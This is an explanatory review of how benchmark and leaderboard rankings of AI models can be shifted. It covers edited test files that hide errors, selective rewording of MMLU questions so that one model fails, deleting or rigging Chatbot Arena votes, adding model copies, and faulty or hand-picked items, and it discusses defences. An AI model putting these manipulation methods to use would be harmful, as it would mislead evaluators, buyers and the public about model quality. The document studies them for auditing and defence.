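The new test has 10,000 items, of which 9,998 are correct and 8,369 are fair, so by the same arithmetic about 1,630 must be both correct and biased. For those people, the model gets the recorded file right but changes its answer when somebody changes the protected details. The original test had 471 biased items, counting both correct and incorrect ones. A report that gave only the new accuracy would show two mistakes in 10,000 and omit the bias.

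In the second result, the model's individual fairness started at 95.29%, so no replacement could add more than 4.71 points. This one added 1.78 points, while accuracy fell by 16.52. Replacing 178 unfair files among the 10,000 with fair ones that the model got right equally often would have produced the same fairness gain without changing accuracy. The result therefore shows that replacing test files can raise the fairness score while lowering accuracy, but not that a higher fairness score requires such a large loss of accuracy.

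"Small subset" therefore doesn't describe these results well, though it would fit a smaller increase in accuracy. Raising accuracy from 84.37% to 86.37% would require changing at least 200 of the 10,000 files, or 2%, and would attract far less attention than a jump to 99.98%. The experiment mainly shows that Li and colleagues could make enough suitable items to remove nearly all of a model's errors.

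An earlier paper, *With False Friends like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), describes hiding errors this way with "hypocritical examples", inputs that a model originally misclassifies and that somebody then edits so that the model gets them right. Tao, Feng and colleagues warn that such inputs could hide a substandard model's mistakes during an evaluation, leading the buyer to trust the score and use the model. Li and colleagues also consider the fairness score, and the possibility that accuracy goes up because fairness goes down.

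Anyone who read a few of the edited files would be suspicious. The ones that Li and colleagues print contain phrases such as "28 years of age years old" and "Forty Hours hours per week", and one gives a person's capital gain as "no capital gain manifestation". But the original descriptions are stilted too, because software filled them in from a template (one says the person holds "a 9th degree"), and few people read through 10,000 census records. A simple search for repeated words would probably catch more of the edited files than a human reader would, unless whoever made them cleaned up the grammar.

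An edit can also make the recorded answer wrong, which is harder to notice. If the changed detail bears on income, the person in the new file might really earn a different amount. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by running RIFair on Adult with two synonym filters. The loose filter accepted any substitute that a language model places close to the original word, which let through swaps such as "Guangzhou" for "China". The strict filter required each version to imply the other. With the loose filter, 51% of pairs withstood the edits, compared with 69% with the strict one, so a good part of the apparent failure under the loose filter may have come from edits that changed the facts. The strict filter is also automated, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can disagree with human judgment.

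### Rewording questions so that one model fails

Leaderboard readers care about the order of the models, so someone who can reword the questions may try to lower one model's score without lowering its rivals' scores. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, using 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They used three open models of similar size, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, targeting one at a time. They could edit the question and its accompanying instructions, but not the four answer options.

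Two existing programs proposed the edits. BAE swaps words for others that fit the context, and DeepWordBug alters individual letters. For each question, the search tries one candidate edit after another and stops when the target gives a wrong answer or the candidates run out. In the plain version, the search ignores the other two models. In the selective version, it also requires them to answer correctly. These are the accuracies, in percent, after BAE's word swaps:

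| Target and type of search | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 59 | 74 | 69 |
| Mistral, plain | 47 | 68 | 64 |
| Mistral, selective | 46 | 74 | 71 |
| Qwen, plain | 51 | 52 | 60 |
| Llama, plain | 53 | 69 | 53 |

The selective search against Mistral gave the clearest result. Mistral's accuracy fell 13 points, while Qwen's did not change and Llama's rose 2. Thirteen points on a 285-question test is about 37 questions, so the search must have changed at least 13% of the test, and it was allowed to change all of it. As in Li and colleagues' study, a large change in accuracy required changing a large share of the items.

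That result did not change the order of the models, because Mistral was already last, but the plain search against Qwen did change it. Qwen fell from first place with 74% to 52%, and Llama took the lead with 60%. Far fewer edits would have been enough. Qwen originally led Llama by 5 points, or about 14 questions, so about 15 rewordings that made only Qwen answer wrongly would have put Llama in front. That is about 5% of the questions, whereas the search reduced Qwen's correct answers by more than 60.

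In the plain searches, which made no attempt to protect other models, the target lost 12 to 22 points under BAE's word swaps and the other models lost 5 to 9. Dubrovsky and colleagues describe the plain search as not very selective and say the gap between the target's loss and the others' rarely exceeded 5 points, but their table shows larger gaps of 6.5, 13.5 and 10.5 points. The other models' losses matter on a real leaderboard with dozens of models. An attacker who shielded only two or three rivals would probably lower the scores of many of the rest, and the maintainer might wonder why nearly every model had got worse.

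Changing letters had less effect than swapping words. In the selective search, DeepWordBug lowered Mistral's score by 12 points, almost as much as BAE, but lowered Llama's by only 6. Dubrovsky and colleagues suggest that language models have become good at handling typos, while a swapped word can change what a question seems to be about. They found that the edits that worked included putting out-of-place words such as "altitude" in technical questions and changing the cue "Answer:" to "note".

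They also compared larger and smaller models from the same family, with the larger one as the target. In the selective search, Qwen2-7B fell from 74% to 58%, while the smaller Qwen2-1.5B rose from 58% to 62% and overtook it. Llama-3.2-11B fell from 69% to 59%, just behind the 3-billion-parameter version at 60%, a gap of about three questions. The Qwen reversal is more convincing, and is the paper's best evidence that selective rewording can reverse a ranking, because the smaller model started 16 points behind.

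Seven entries in the paper's main results come from the college chemistry subject alone, and six of them compare a model's chemistry score after the edits with its score on all subjects before the edits. Llama's apparent fall from 69% to 32% is one of these six, and some of that drop may only mean that chemistry is harder. The results for the selective search that targeted Qwen are also incomplete, because Qwen's fall from 74% to 47% was measured on the full set but the Llama score beside it covers only chemistry.

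Two tables also contradict each other. The plain BAE search against Qwen2-7B left the model at 52% in the three-model comparison and at 69% in the family comparison. The plain search ignores the other models, so the result should not depend on which ones are included. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is a reason to wait for a replication before relying on any single figure.

### Paraphrases, and why raising a score was harder

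Swapped words can look odd, so Dubrovsky and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase whole questions. It wrote five versions of each question, and they scored each version on whether the target model got it wrong and whether the other models kept their original answers, weighting the two equally. They then trained the paraphrasing model on the best versions, or on pairs of a good and a bad version, and repeated the process up to three times.

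The target, called Qwen2.5-7B in the results, fell from 81% to 75% with an untrained paraphraser and to 71% after three rounds of training the paraphraser on pairs. The other models mostly lost a few points, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 4 in several runs. The effect was smaller than with word swaps, but the questions read naturally. For example, "Large triplet repeat expansions can be detected by" became a question about how to identify such expansions, and a reader comparing the two would have little to object to. When the researchers relaxed the requirement to leave the other models unaffected, the paraphrases often drifted from the original meaning, and the target's accuracy did not fall noticeably further.

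Each round of training took only eight minutes on a single high-end graphics processor, and the whole paraphrasing experiment took about five hours. But the work required access to the models. Dubrovsky and colleagues ran all of them on their own machines and could read the probability that each one assigned to every answer. They present the paraphrasing method as a way to work without a target's internals, but their appendix lists the same model as both target and paraphraser, and the procedure there scores answers by their probabilities. An outsider who sees only a commercial model's final answers would have less information to work with.

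Raising the target's score was much harder. The researchers managed it only by giving the target 95% of the weight and nearly ignoring the other models. The target then rose from 81% to 86%, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 64% to 48%. The target's gain was modest, but Llama's drop would also help somebody who wants the target to rank first. Together, the two changes widened the target's lead over Llama from 17 points to 38.

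Differences between the tasks probably explain most of why Li and colleagues could remove nearly every error while Dubrovsky and colleagues gained 5 points. A model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 has two possible answers, and a small change to a file near the cutoff can be enough to correct the prediction. An exam question has one right answer out of four, and rewording it seldom supplies knowledge that a model lacks. Rewording can easily confuse a model that does have the knowledge, which would explain why scores were easier to lower than to raise. Someone who can replace questions can inflate a score more easily than someone who can only reword them, because the new questions can be ones that the model already answers correctly.

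All of these language models are small by current standards, and the largest has 11 billion parameters. The experiments don't show how much the same edits would change the scores of the leading models of late 2026. Those models make fewer mistakes on such exam questions, which leaves less room to inflate their scores, and outsiders usually can't see their internals. The edits may also cause them to make fewer errors than the smaller models did. But when two leading models are only a few questions apart, selective edits would need to work on only a few questions to change which one scores higher.

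### Rankings that changed without an attacker

Model rankings can also change when the edits aren't aimed at any particular model. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on all 14,042 MMLU questions and changed only how they presented and scored the answers. For example, they replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols, or put the correct answer in the same position every time. In another version, they showed the model one answer option at a time and chose the one it found most probable. The questions kept the same meaning, but some models moved by as many as eight places in the ranking.

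Shuffling the answer options gives the closest comparison with a deliberate edit. Alzahrani and colleagues did this with questions from three subjects, after checking by hand that no option referred to another, as "all of the above" does. Yi-6b lost 8.3 points and dropped from third place to ninth, while Llama2-13b-chat gained 6 points and climbed from ninth to fifth. The top two models kept their places, even though the leader lost 5 points.

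Models moved so far in the rankings partly because scores in the middle of the table were close together. Eight of the 11 models started within ten points of one another, so a change of a few points could move a model past several others. Some models were also much steadier than others of about the same size. Mistral-7b and Llama2-7b, for example, never moved more than two places. Alzahrani and colleagues suspect that the less stable models had adapted to the benchmark's usual format during training, but they could not check because the developers had not published the training data.

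These models date from 2023, so the exact sizes of the effects are out of date, but the result still affects how to read the selective attacks. Dubrovsky and colleagues compared each model's score on the edited questions with its score on the original wording, but not with its score on randomly reworded questions. If harmless changes alone can lower a model's score by several points, then some of Mistral's 13-point loss may be ordinary sensitivity to wording, and the other two models' scores may have stayed steady largely because the search rejected edits that made them fail. Testing the models on a random rewording of the same 285 questions would separate the effect of rewording from the effect of the search.

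It would also help to know how many questions each search edited. A format change affects every item, but a single sentence can describe it, and anyone with the original questions can undo it and score the models again. Selective edits differ from question to question, so a reader needs the original text of each item to undo them and a count of the changed items to judge them. Dubrovsky and colleagues report the change in accuracy but not that count. A 13-point loss required edits to at least 37 questions, but the actual number could be higher.

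## How few votes decide first place on a public leaderboard?

Removing two votes from a public set of 57,477 cast on Chatbot Arena changes which model ranks first. Chatbot Arena is the best known of the arenas, the leaderboards that rank models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt and chooses between two unnamed models' answers, so each vote is a test item that the visitor both writes and marks. Researchers have most precisely counted the items that decide a ranking for arenas.

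### From votes to ranks

Most arenas rank models with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also suits sports teams. It gives each model i a score θᵢ and assumes that the chance of i beating j depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. If their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring model has a 73% chance. Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model and rescales the scores so that a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% win rate.

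Suppose an arena has four models and only three pairs have met. A beat C in 60 of 100 votes, B beat D in 60 of 100, and D beat C in 51 of 101. With so few pairings, the score gap between two models that have met is the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses. The gap is 0.41 for A over C and for B over D, and 0.02 for D over C. If C's score is 0, then D has 0.02, A has 0.41 and B has 0.43, so B ranks first.

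A and B have identical records and have never been compared directly. B leads because its opponent, D, beat A's opponent, C, by one vote. If one visitor who chose D had chosen C instead, C would lead D by 51 to 50 and A would rank first.

A vote's effect in an arena depends on which models have been compared and how often, whereas a question on an ordinary test has a fixed weight.

### How to find the votes that matter

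There are 1.65 billion ways to choose two votes from 57,477, and testing each one means fitting the model again. For sets of twenty or fifty votes, a full search is hopeless. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, use a shortcut:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes. To test first place, pair the leader with each of the other models, starting with its closest rival.
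2. For every vote, estimate how much the gap between the two models would change if that vote disappeared.
3. Pick the votes whose removal would shrink the gap most, up to a chosen limit such as 1% of the data.
4. Delete those votes, fit the model again and see whether the order has reversed. If it hasn't, move on to the next pair.

The estimate in the second step comes from giving each vote n a weight wₙ, which is 1 if the vote stays and 0 if it goes. Let Iₙ be the rate at which the gap changes as wₙ changes, measured at the full data. Then, for a set S of dropped votes,

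gap without S ≈ gap − (sum of Iₙ over the votes in S)

This is a first-order approximation that treats each vote's effect as linear and ignores how votes interact. Because the effects add up, the worst k votes are the k with the largest Iₙ, which can be found by sorting the votes instead of searching through combinations. A check on about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a personal computer.

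A vote's influence grows with how surprising its result was, measured as the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted chance of winning. If the leader has a 95% predicted chance of beating a weak model, a win has a surprise of 0.05 and a loss has a surprise of −0.95, so one loss lowers the leader's score about 19 times as much as one win raises it.

The final step refits the scores without approximation, so if their order reverses, dropping those votes does change the ranking, and anyone with the data can confirm it. If the method finds no such set of votes, one may still exist, because the method can miss votes that matter a great deal together but don't stand out individually, which statisticians call masking. The number of dropped votes the method reports is therefore an upper limit on the flip count for removal.

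Tamara Broderick, who also worked on the arena study, published the general method with Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager in 2020 as *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, before it was applied to leaderboards. They asked how much a statistical conclusion could change if someone dropped the small share of the data that most affects it. They found that an analysis can be statistically significant and still depend on very few observations.

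### Two votes on Chatbot Arena, 92 on MT-bench

Huang, Shen and colleagues applied the check to several arenas and to MT-bench, a set of 80 written questions on which expert annotators compared six models. The last column shows how many votes had to be removed to change the group in first place under a more cautious ranking, in which models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a place.

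| Leaderboard | Votes in the data | Votes dropped to change first place | Share of all votes | Votes dropped to change the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% | 92 |

The Chatbot Arena votes compare models from the GPT-4 era, and the two that traded places were both preview versions of GPT-4, so the votes are not evidence of which model leads today. Lower rankings were just as sensitive to small changes. Removing three votes changed the top five, and removing one vote swapped the models in 10th and 11th place.

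In both of the deciding votes, a GPT-4 preview lost to a much weaker open model. One visitor asked how to package Python classes for others to install, and the other asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Huang, Shen and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, a later model, which judged GPT-4's answer clearly more useful both times. A maintainer could reasonably delete those votes as mistakes, but doing so would decide which model came first.

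Changing the leader on MT-bench required removing by far the largest share of votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that its expert annotators and carefully designed questions may explain this. Its leader may also have been further ahead of the other five models. When they deleted every vote involving Chatbot Arena's second-placed model, the number of removals needed to change the leader rose from 2 to 38, and deleting the second- to fifth-placed models raised it to 63. Close rivals evidently explain much of the fragility. Sports rankings can also be fragile, and removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top-ranked team in NBA history.

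MT-bench's 92 votes are fairly close to Search Arena's 61, although the shares differ by a factor of eleven. The share is more useful for judging how much of the evidence supports a ranking, but the count matters to somebody who wants to change the ranking.

Some of these numbers are probably higher than the true minimum. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) ran a similar search in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. They needed 5 deletions on the same Chatbot Arena votes and 179 on Webdev Arena, while Huang, Shen and colleagues had needed 2 and 18. Both teams confirmed their results by refitting the model, so unless they treated ties differently, the search that needed more deletions missed a smaller set that would also have worked.

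The table has a similar problem, because its figure of 160 deletions for Webdev Arena can't be the minimum. Webdev Arena had a single leader even in the cautious ranking, where models with overlapping intervals share places. The 18 deletions that put another model ahead of it would also have ended its sole lead. On Search Arena, the cautious ranking changed after fewer deletions than the ordinary one, which is possible because a new model only has to join the top group, without overtaking another model.

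### Does it matter if two near-equals swap?

Chatbot Arena's top two were close to a dead heat. Huang, Shen and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, repeated this 100 times, and found that the leader kept first place in 77 of the trials. Losing 1% of the votes at random typically moves a gap by only a tenth of its standard error. A leader that falls in 23 trials out of 100 is therefore probably ahead by less than a tenth of a standard error, which is practically nothing. (The leaders of the other arenas survived all 100 trials, but a leader ahead by only a third of a standard error would usually do so too.)

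There is a good case that the swap is harmless, because visitors liked the two models about equally and a buyer would have got much the same quality from either.

But arena rankings affect which models people use, what companies say in their publicity, and who gets funding, as Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking*. If two votes decide first place, they also decide which company gets to announce it. A buyer who chooses the first-place model loses little, but the company in second place may lose a lot, and anyone who reads "first" as "better" is misled. A near-tie is therefore a good reason to report a tie instead of listing the models as first and second.

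In the approximate ranking used by Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own, so several models can tie for first. Arena used the same reasoning in 2025 when it replied to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper that criticized its testing of unreleased models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had reported that submitting the same model twice gave different scores. Arena answered that the two scores, 1069 and 1054, had overlapping intervals and differed only by the expected noise, and by that standard a first place that depends on two votes is also noise.

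Shared ranks reduce the problem but don't remove it, since deleting 29 votes still changed the group at the top of Chatbot Arena. Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a harder test by requiring the lower model to overtake the higher one by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average, but for several datasets that was still a tiny share of the votes.

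### What visitors can do by adding votes

On the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed first place by reversing 3 votes, deleting 5 or adding 9. Only an arena's operator can reverse or delete votes, so a dishonest visitor has to add them, which takes more votes. The researchers also chose which models their nine added votes compared, whereas a real visitor gets whichever two models the site offers.

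Two teams simulated this more realistic case in early 2025, using about 1.7 million past votes from Chatbot Arena. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with the site's developers and simulated an attacker who votes only when the target model appears. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, or about 0.04% of the total, and the attacker had to open 45,000 comparisons to cast them. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. The model in 129th place needed only 381 to climb four places, because fewer votes determined its rank and those of its neighbours.

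Most of that effort is spent waiting for the target model to appear, since any one model is in only about 1% of comparisons. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) had their attacker vote in every comparison, including those without the target. If the attacker knew which models had written the answers, 20,000 such votes raised the target by about ten places on average. Voting only for the target raised it by about four. They also report that a few hundred votes can improve a model's rank.

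Fleisig and colleagues took about 100,000 public votes on 55 models and added up to 10,000 more, each between a random pair. They compared two ways of voting:

- A slow method recalculates the scores before each vote and chooses whichever answer helps the target more. It raised models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 by more than ten.
- A quick rule votes for the target whenever it appears, and otherwise for the weaker of the two models. It raised models by up to 15 places and brought 15 of them into the top five, compared with eight for the slow method.

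Gains of two or three places took far fewer added votes: for many models, fewer than 2,000, or under 2% of the total. Models already in second to fourth place were harder to move.

A climb of fifteen places may not reflect a large change in score. The models that rose most easily sat just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores. A 50-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 57%, and a crowded leaderboard can fit many models into 50 points. As with first place, rank exaggerates small differences in how often people prefer one model to another.

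These percentages do not apply directly to Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Two percent of five million is 100,000 votes, which would be hard to cast unnoticed. Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the dataset in the experiment, so their rankings are easier to change. None of the teams tried to change rankings on a live site. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking.

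### Why votes on other models count

In the four-model example, one vote between C and D decided the order of A and B. Fleisig and colleagues explain this weakness through the Borda count, a voting system in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Earlier work had shown that the Bradley-Terry model implicitly ranks by the same quantity, a candidate's average chance of beating the others. For example, when every pair of models has met equally often, the Bradley-Terry order is exactly the order of total wins.

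Under the Borda count, a candidate with no hope of winning can change who wins. Suppose 100 people choose between A and B, with 45 preferring A and 55 preferring B. B wins. Now C joins. The 45 rank the candidates A, C, B, and the 55 rank them B, A, C. The points are

A = 45 × 2 + 55 × 1 = 145

B = 45 × 0 + 55 × 2 = 110

C = 45 × 1 + 55 × 0 = 45

A now wins easily, although the same 55 people still prefer B to A. C helped A by taking points from B among A's supporters and none from A.

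A company could exploit this by submitting models instead of votes. Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of whichever existing model helped the target most, giving each copy the same results as the original. Most targets rose one to seven places, but one rose from 19th to 4th. Removing a model can also change the order. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. An operator that retires a model and discards its votes may unintentionally reorder the leaderboard in the same way.

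A visitor can also raise a model's rank without dishonest votes, by repeatedly asking questions in a language the model handles unusually well and voting sincerely for the better answer. This is like choosing which items go into a test, because every prompt is genuine but the mix favours one model. In Fleisig and colleagues' simulation, extra comparisons in Hungarian raised Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th, and as few as 500 added prompts changed some models' ranks. Adding copies of models and then choosing prompts raised one model by 45 places.

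### Defences and Arena's current rules

The simplest defences make each false vote more expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues recommend requiring logins, limiting how much one account can do, and testing whether users are people or bots. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users when they began their study, and it was adding logins and more bot tests when they published it. They acknowledge that an attacker with enough money could still hire many people to vote. Requiring a login may also change who takes part and what they ask.

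An operator can also discard suspicious votes. Min and colleagues tried ignoring any vote in which a strong favourite lost. With their strictest setting, 20,000 rigged votes still raised the target by six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. The filter also discards honest votes, because visitors sometimes prefer the weaker model's answer, and removing these upsets pushes the ranking towards the order it already had. A filter like this would probably have removed the two votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena, whether or not they were sincere.

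Neither measure does much to counter copied models or lopsided prompts. To limit the effect of copies, Fleisig and colleagues borrow from a variant of the Borda count that gives a voter's first choice 1 point, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, so that weak candidates matter less. Nauru elects its parliament this way, and researchers have found such tactics much less effective there than in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda count. A partial version of this weighting cut the largest gain from added copies from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Applying the weighting in full raised the average gain to 4.39 places.

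For prompts, they suggest sorting questions into groups, such as languages, and giving each group a fixed weight, so that Hungarian questions would have the same total weight however many were submitted. The operator then has to choose the groups. Fleisig and colleagues got gains of up to 14 places by splitting prompts according to whether they involved things like creativity or maths, so balancing the languages alone would not be enough.

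Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, mostly concerns how models enter the ranking. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears. At 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 21 points either side of the model's score. If people voted on a model before its public release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies may still test several unreleased versions of a model. Arena reweights votes to correct for showing some models more often than others, but this does not correct for visitors submitting some kinds of prompts more often than others. The policy sets out no measures against vote fraud.

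Arena has published its ranking code, has logged changes to its method since July 2025, and releases only a fraction of its votes. It says that anyone can therefore audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can rerun the calculation on the released votes and find which of them matter most, as Huang, Shen and colleagues did, but only Arena can count how many votes separate first place from second on the live leaderboard.

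## How much do faulty or hand-picked items shift scores when nobody means to deceive?

Test items can distort a ranking even if nobody has tampered with them. Question writers make mistakes, and benchmark makers often prefer questions that current models get wrong, to make the test harder. Removing badly written questions has moved leading models by up to two places in a ranking. Picking a few dozen items that one model fails can make it score several points lower than an equally good model.

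### Badly written questions

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, taking up to 1,000 questions from each, and ran 10 models on them. Language models acting as judges looked for three kinds of flaw:

- contamination, meaning that the question and its answer appear online, where a model may have memorised them;
- shortcuts, meaning that models can pick the right answer from the options alone, without working out what the question was;
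- writing errors, meaning breaches of 19 rules that educators use for exam questions, such as having only one right answer and avoiding vague words like "mostly".

Educators consider a question unacceptable if it breaks two or more of the 19 rules. By the judges' count, more than 90% of the questions in 7 of the 12 benchmarks broke at least two. Averaged over the benchmarks, the models got 75% of these questions right, compared with 84% of the others. They did worse on the unacceptable questions in all 11 benchmarks that allowed a comparison. In the twelfth, HellaSwag, every question broke at least two rules.

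Balepur and colleagues then removed every question with two or more writing errors and ranked the models again. For comparison, they also removed equally many questions at random, averaging over 100 random draws. These are the accuracies and ranks of the top six models:

| Model | All questions | After random removal | After removing badly written questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% (1st) | 91.6% (1st) | 95.8% (2nd) |
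| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.4% (2nd) | 90.8% (3rd) | 93.7% (4th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% (3rd) | 90.9% (2nd) | 96.1% (1st) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.8% (4th) | 89.9% (4th) | 95.3% (3rd) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 83.2% (5th) | 87.2% (5th) | 91.9% (6th) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.5% (6th) | 86.8% (6th) | 92.7% (5th) |

Removing questions with writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Only half of each move seems to come from the writing errors, because removing questions at random also moved both models by one place. It's odd that random removal changed the scores, since the average score across many random samples should match the score on the full test. The random samples probably contained as many questions from each benchmark as the cleaned-up test did. Benchmarks with few well-written questions would then have nearly disappeared from both,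 leaving a different mix of subjects.

Compared with random removal, removing badly written questions swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and fifth with sixth. Balepur and colleagues used a significance test to confirm that the reordering was larger than chance would produce. But they removed most of the questions in most of the benchmarks, and the new leader was ahead by only 0.3 points. The experiment doesn't show the smallest number of removals that would change first place, so a much smaller set of bad questions might have been enough.

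Removing contaminated questions left all ten ranks unchanged, and so did removing questions with shortcuts. Models score higher on contaminated questions in some benchmarks (on MMLU, 85% compared with 75% on the rest), but the advantage was similar enough across models that their order did not change. The judge often missed questions that people could find online, so the "clean" set probably still contained some contaminated questions, which weakens the evidence on contamination.

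The judges were imperfect at identifying writing errors too. The best single judge scored 0.53 for agreement with people, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the rules also affect a language model less than a nervous student. For example, listing numerical options out of order breaks a rule but doesn't make the question unanswerable.

Repairing a benchmark can introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with extra wrong options written by a language model. Balepur and colleagues found that at least one supposedly wrong option was correct in 10% of MMLU questions and 22% of MMLU-Pro questions. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but "does not change" is listed as a wrong option. The models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, and some of that drop must come from such questions.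 Asking a model to fix the questions doesn't solve the problem. After GPT-5.2 rewrote questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, 64% still had two or more writing errors and 56% had a new one.

### Wrong answers in the key

A wrong entry in the answer key distorts scores more directly than clumsy wording, because it marks a model's correct answer as wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for such entries in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and crowdworkers checked them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. In ImageNet's validation set, a standard collection of 50,000 labelled photographs, at least 6% were wrong, or about 3,000 images.

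Only 51% of the labels the algorithm flagged were wrong, so a maintainer who deleted every flagged item would have thrown out almost as many good items as bad ones.

Even with this many errors, Northcutt and colleagues found that removing or correcting the wrong labels did not change how the models ranked on the benchmarks. The arithmetic suggests why. If a share e of the key is wrong, and neither of two models ever matches the wrong entries, then

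measured lead = (1 − e) × lead on the correctly labelled items

With 6% of the answer key wrong, a 5-point lead shrinks to 4.7 points. Wrong entries can reverse the order only if the trailing model agrees with them more often than the leader does. That can happen when the training labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the test labels, since a large model may learn those mistakes.

Northcutt and colleagues found that making mislabelled images more common can change which model scores higher. When models are scored on corrected ImageNet labels, the small model ResNet-18 beats the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of originally mislabelled images rises by 6%. If that means six percentage points, it equals replacing about 3,000 of the 50,000 images. On the CIFAR-10 image set, a rise of 5% puts the small model VGG-11 ahead of VGG-19. Ordinary maintenance rarely changes that much of a benchmark.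 The result is more relevant to a company whose own data is messier than ImageNet, because the model at the top of the leaderboard may not be the best one for that data.

Those test sets are old, and anyone can check most of their items, such as a photograph of a dog. Expert questions are harder to check. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 of them, at roughly graduate level or above, in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of its physics questions, in which 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers, so a physicist who answered all 99 correctly would score at most 84%.

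The 16 questions make up 16% of the sample but 0.64% of the whole exam, so these errors alone can change a model's total score by at most 0.64 points. There's little reason to assume that the whole exam has the same error rate, which would mean about 400 wrong answers. The reviewers had kept only text questions that had an exact answer and needed several steps of physical reasoning, and a long derivation gives the question writer more chances to make a mistake. The reviewers reported the errors to the exam's organisers. Correcting them would change the test, so later scores would be comparable with earlier ones only if each report specified the version used.

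### Why hard tests collect faulty questions

The way people build hard benchmarks may explain part of this error rate. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, present Humanity's Last Exam as a response to models scoring above 90% on tests such as MMLU, which leaves little room to tell the best ones apart. The organisers therefore tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer correctly (University of Sydney, 2026).

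A filter that keeps only the questions a model fails will keep hard questions, but also questions with a wrong answer in the key, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 20 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and the model answers 90% of the sound questions correctly. The filter keeps the 98 sound questions that the model fails and all 20 faulty ones, which raises the faulty share from 2% to 17%.

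More generally, if a share e of the submitted questions is faulty and the model fails a share f of the sound ones,

faulty share after filtering = e / (e + (1 − e) × f)

The problem gets worse as models improve. If a model fails only 2% of the sound questions, about half of the surviving questions are faulty. These inputs are invented, so the 17% is close to the rate in the physics sample only by coincidence. Expert review after the filter can remove many of the faulty questions, but mistakes are far more common among the questions the experts review than in the original submissions.

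Questions that every model fails are a good place to look for errors. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question sets, all twelve models missed the same 107 questions. One refers to a figure that isn't in the dataset. Another has a garbled correct option. In a third, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the answer key has "check the pulse". On each of these three, all the models gave the same answer, which didn't match the key. If the questions were merely difficult, the wrong answers would probably be more scattered. No clinician has judged the 107 questions, so the study concludes only that they need review. Some may be sound questions on which all twelve models share a misconception.

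### Choosing items that one model fails

Choosing questions because a model fails them also distorts comparisons, even when every answer in the key is correct. Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of a large pool of questions correctly, and B is no more or less likely to fail a question when A fails it. A benchmark maker draws 1,000 questions at random, decides the test is too easy, and replaces 50 randomly chosen questions with 50 that A fails.

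Model A now gets 80% of the remaining 950 questions right and none of the new 50, for an expected total of 760, or 76%. Model B gets 80% of both, so its expected score is 80%. The test's maker replaced 5% of the questions only to make the test harder, but the change put two equally good models four points apart.

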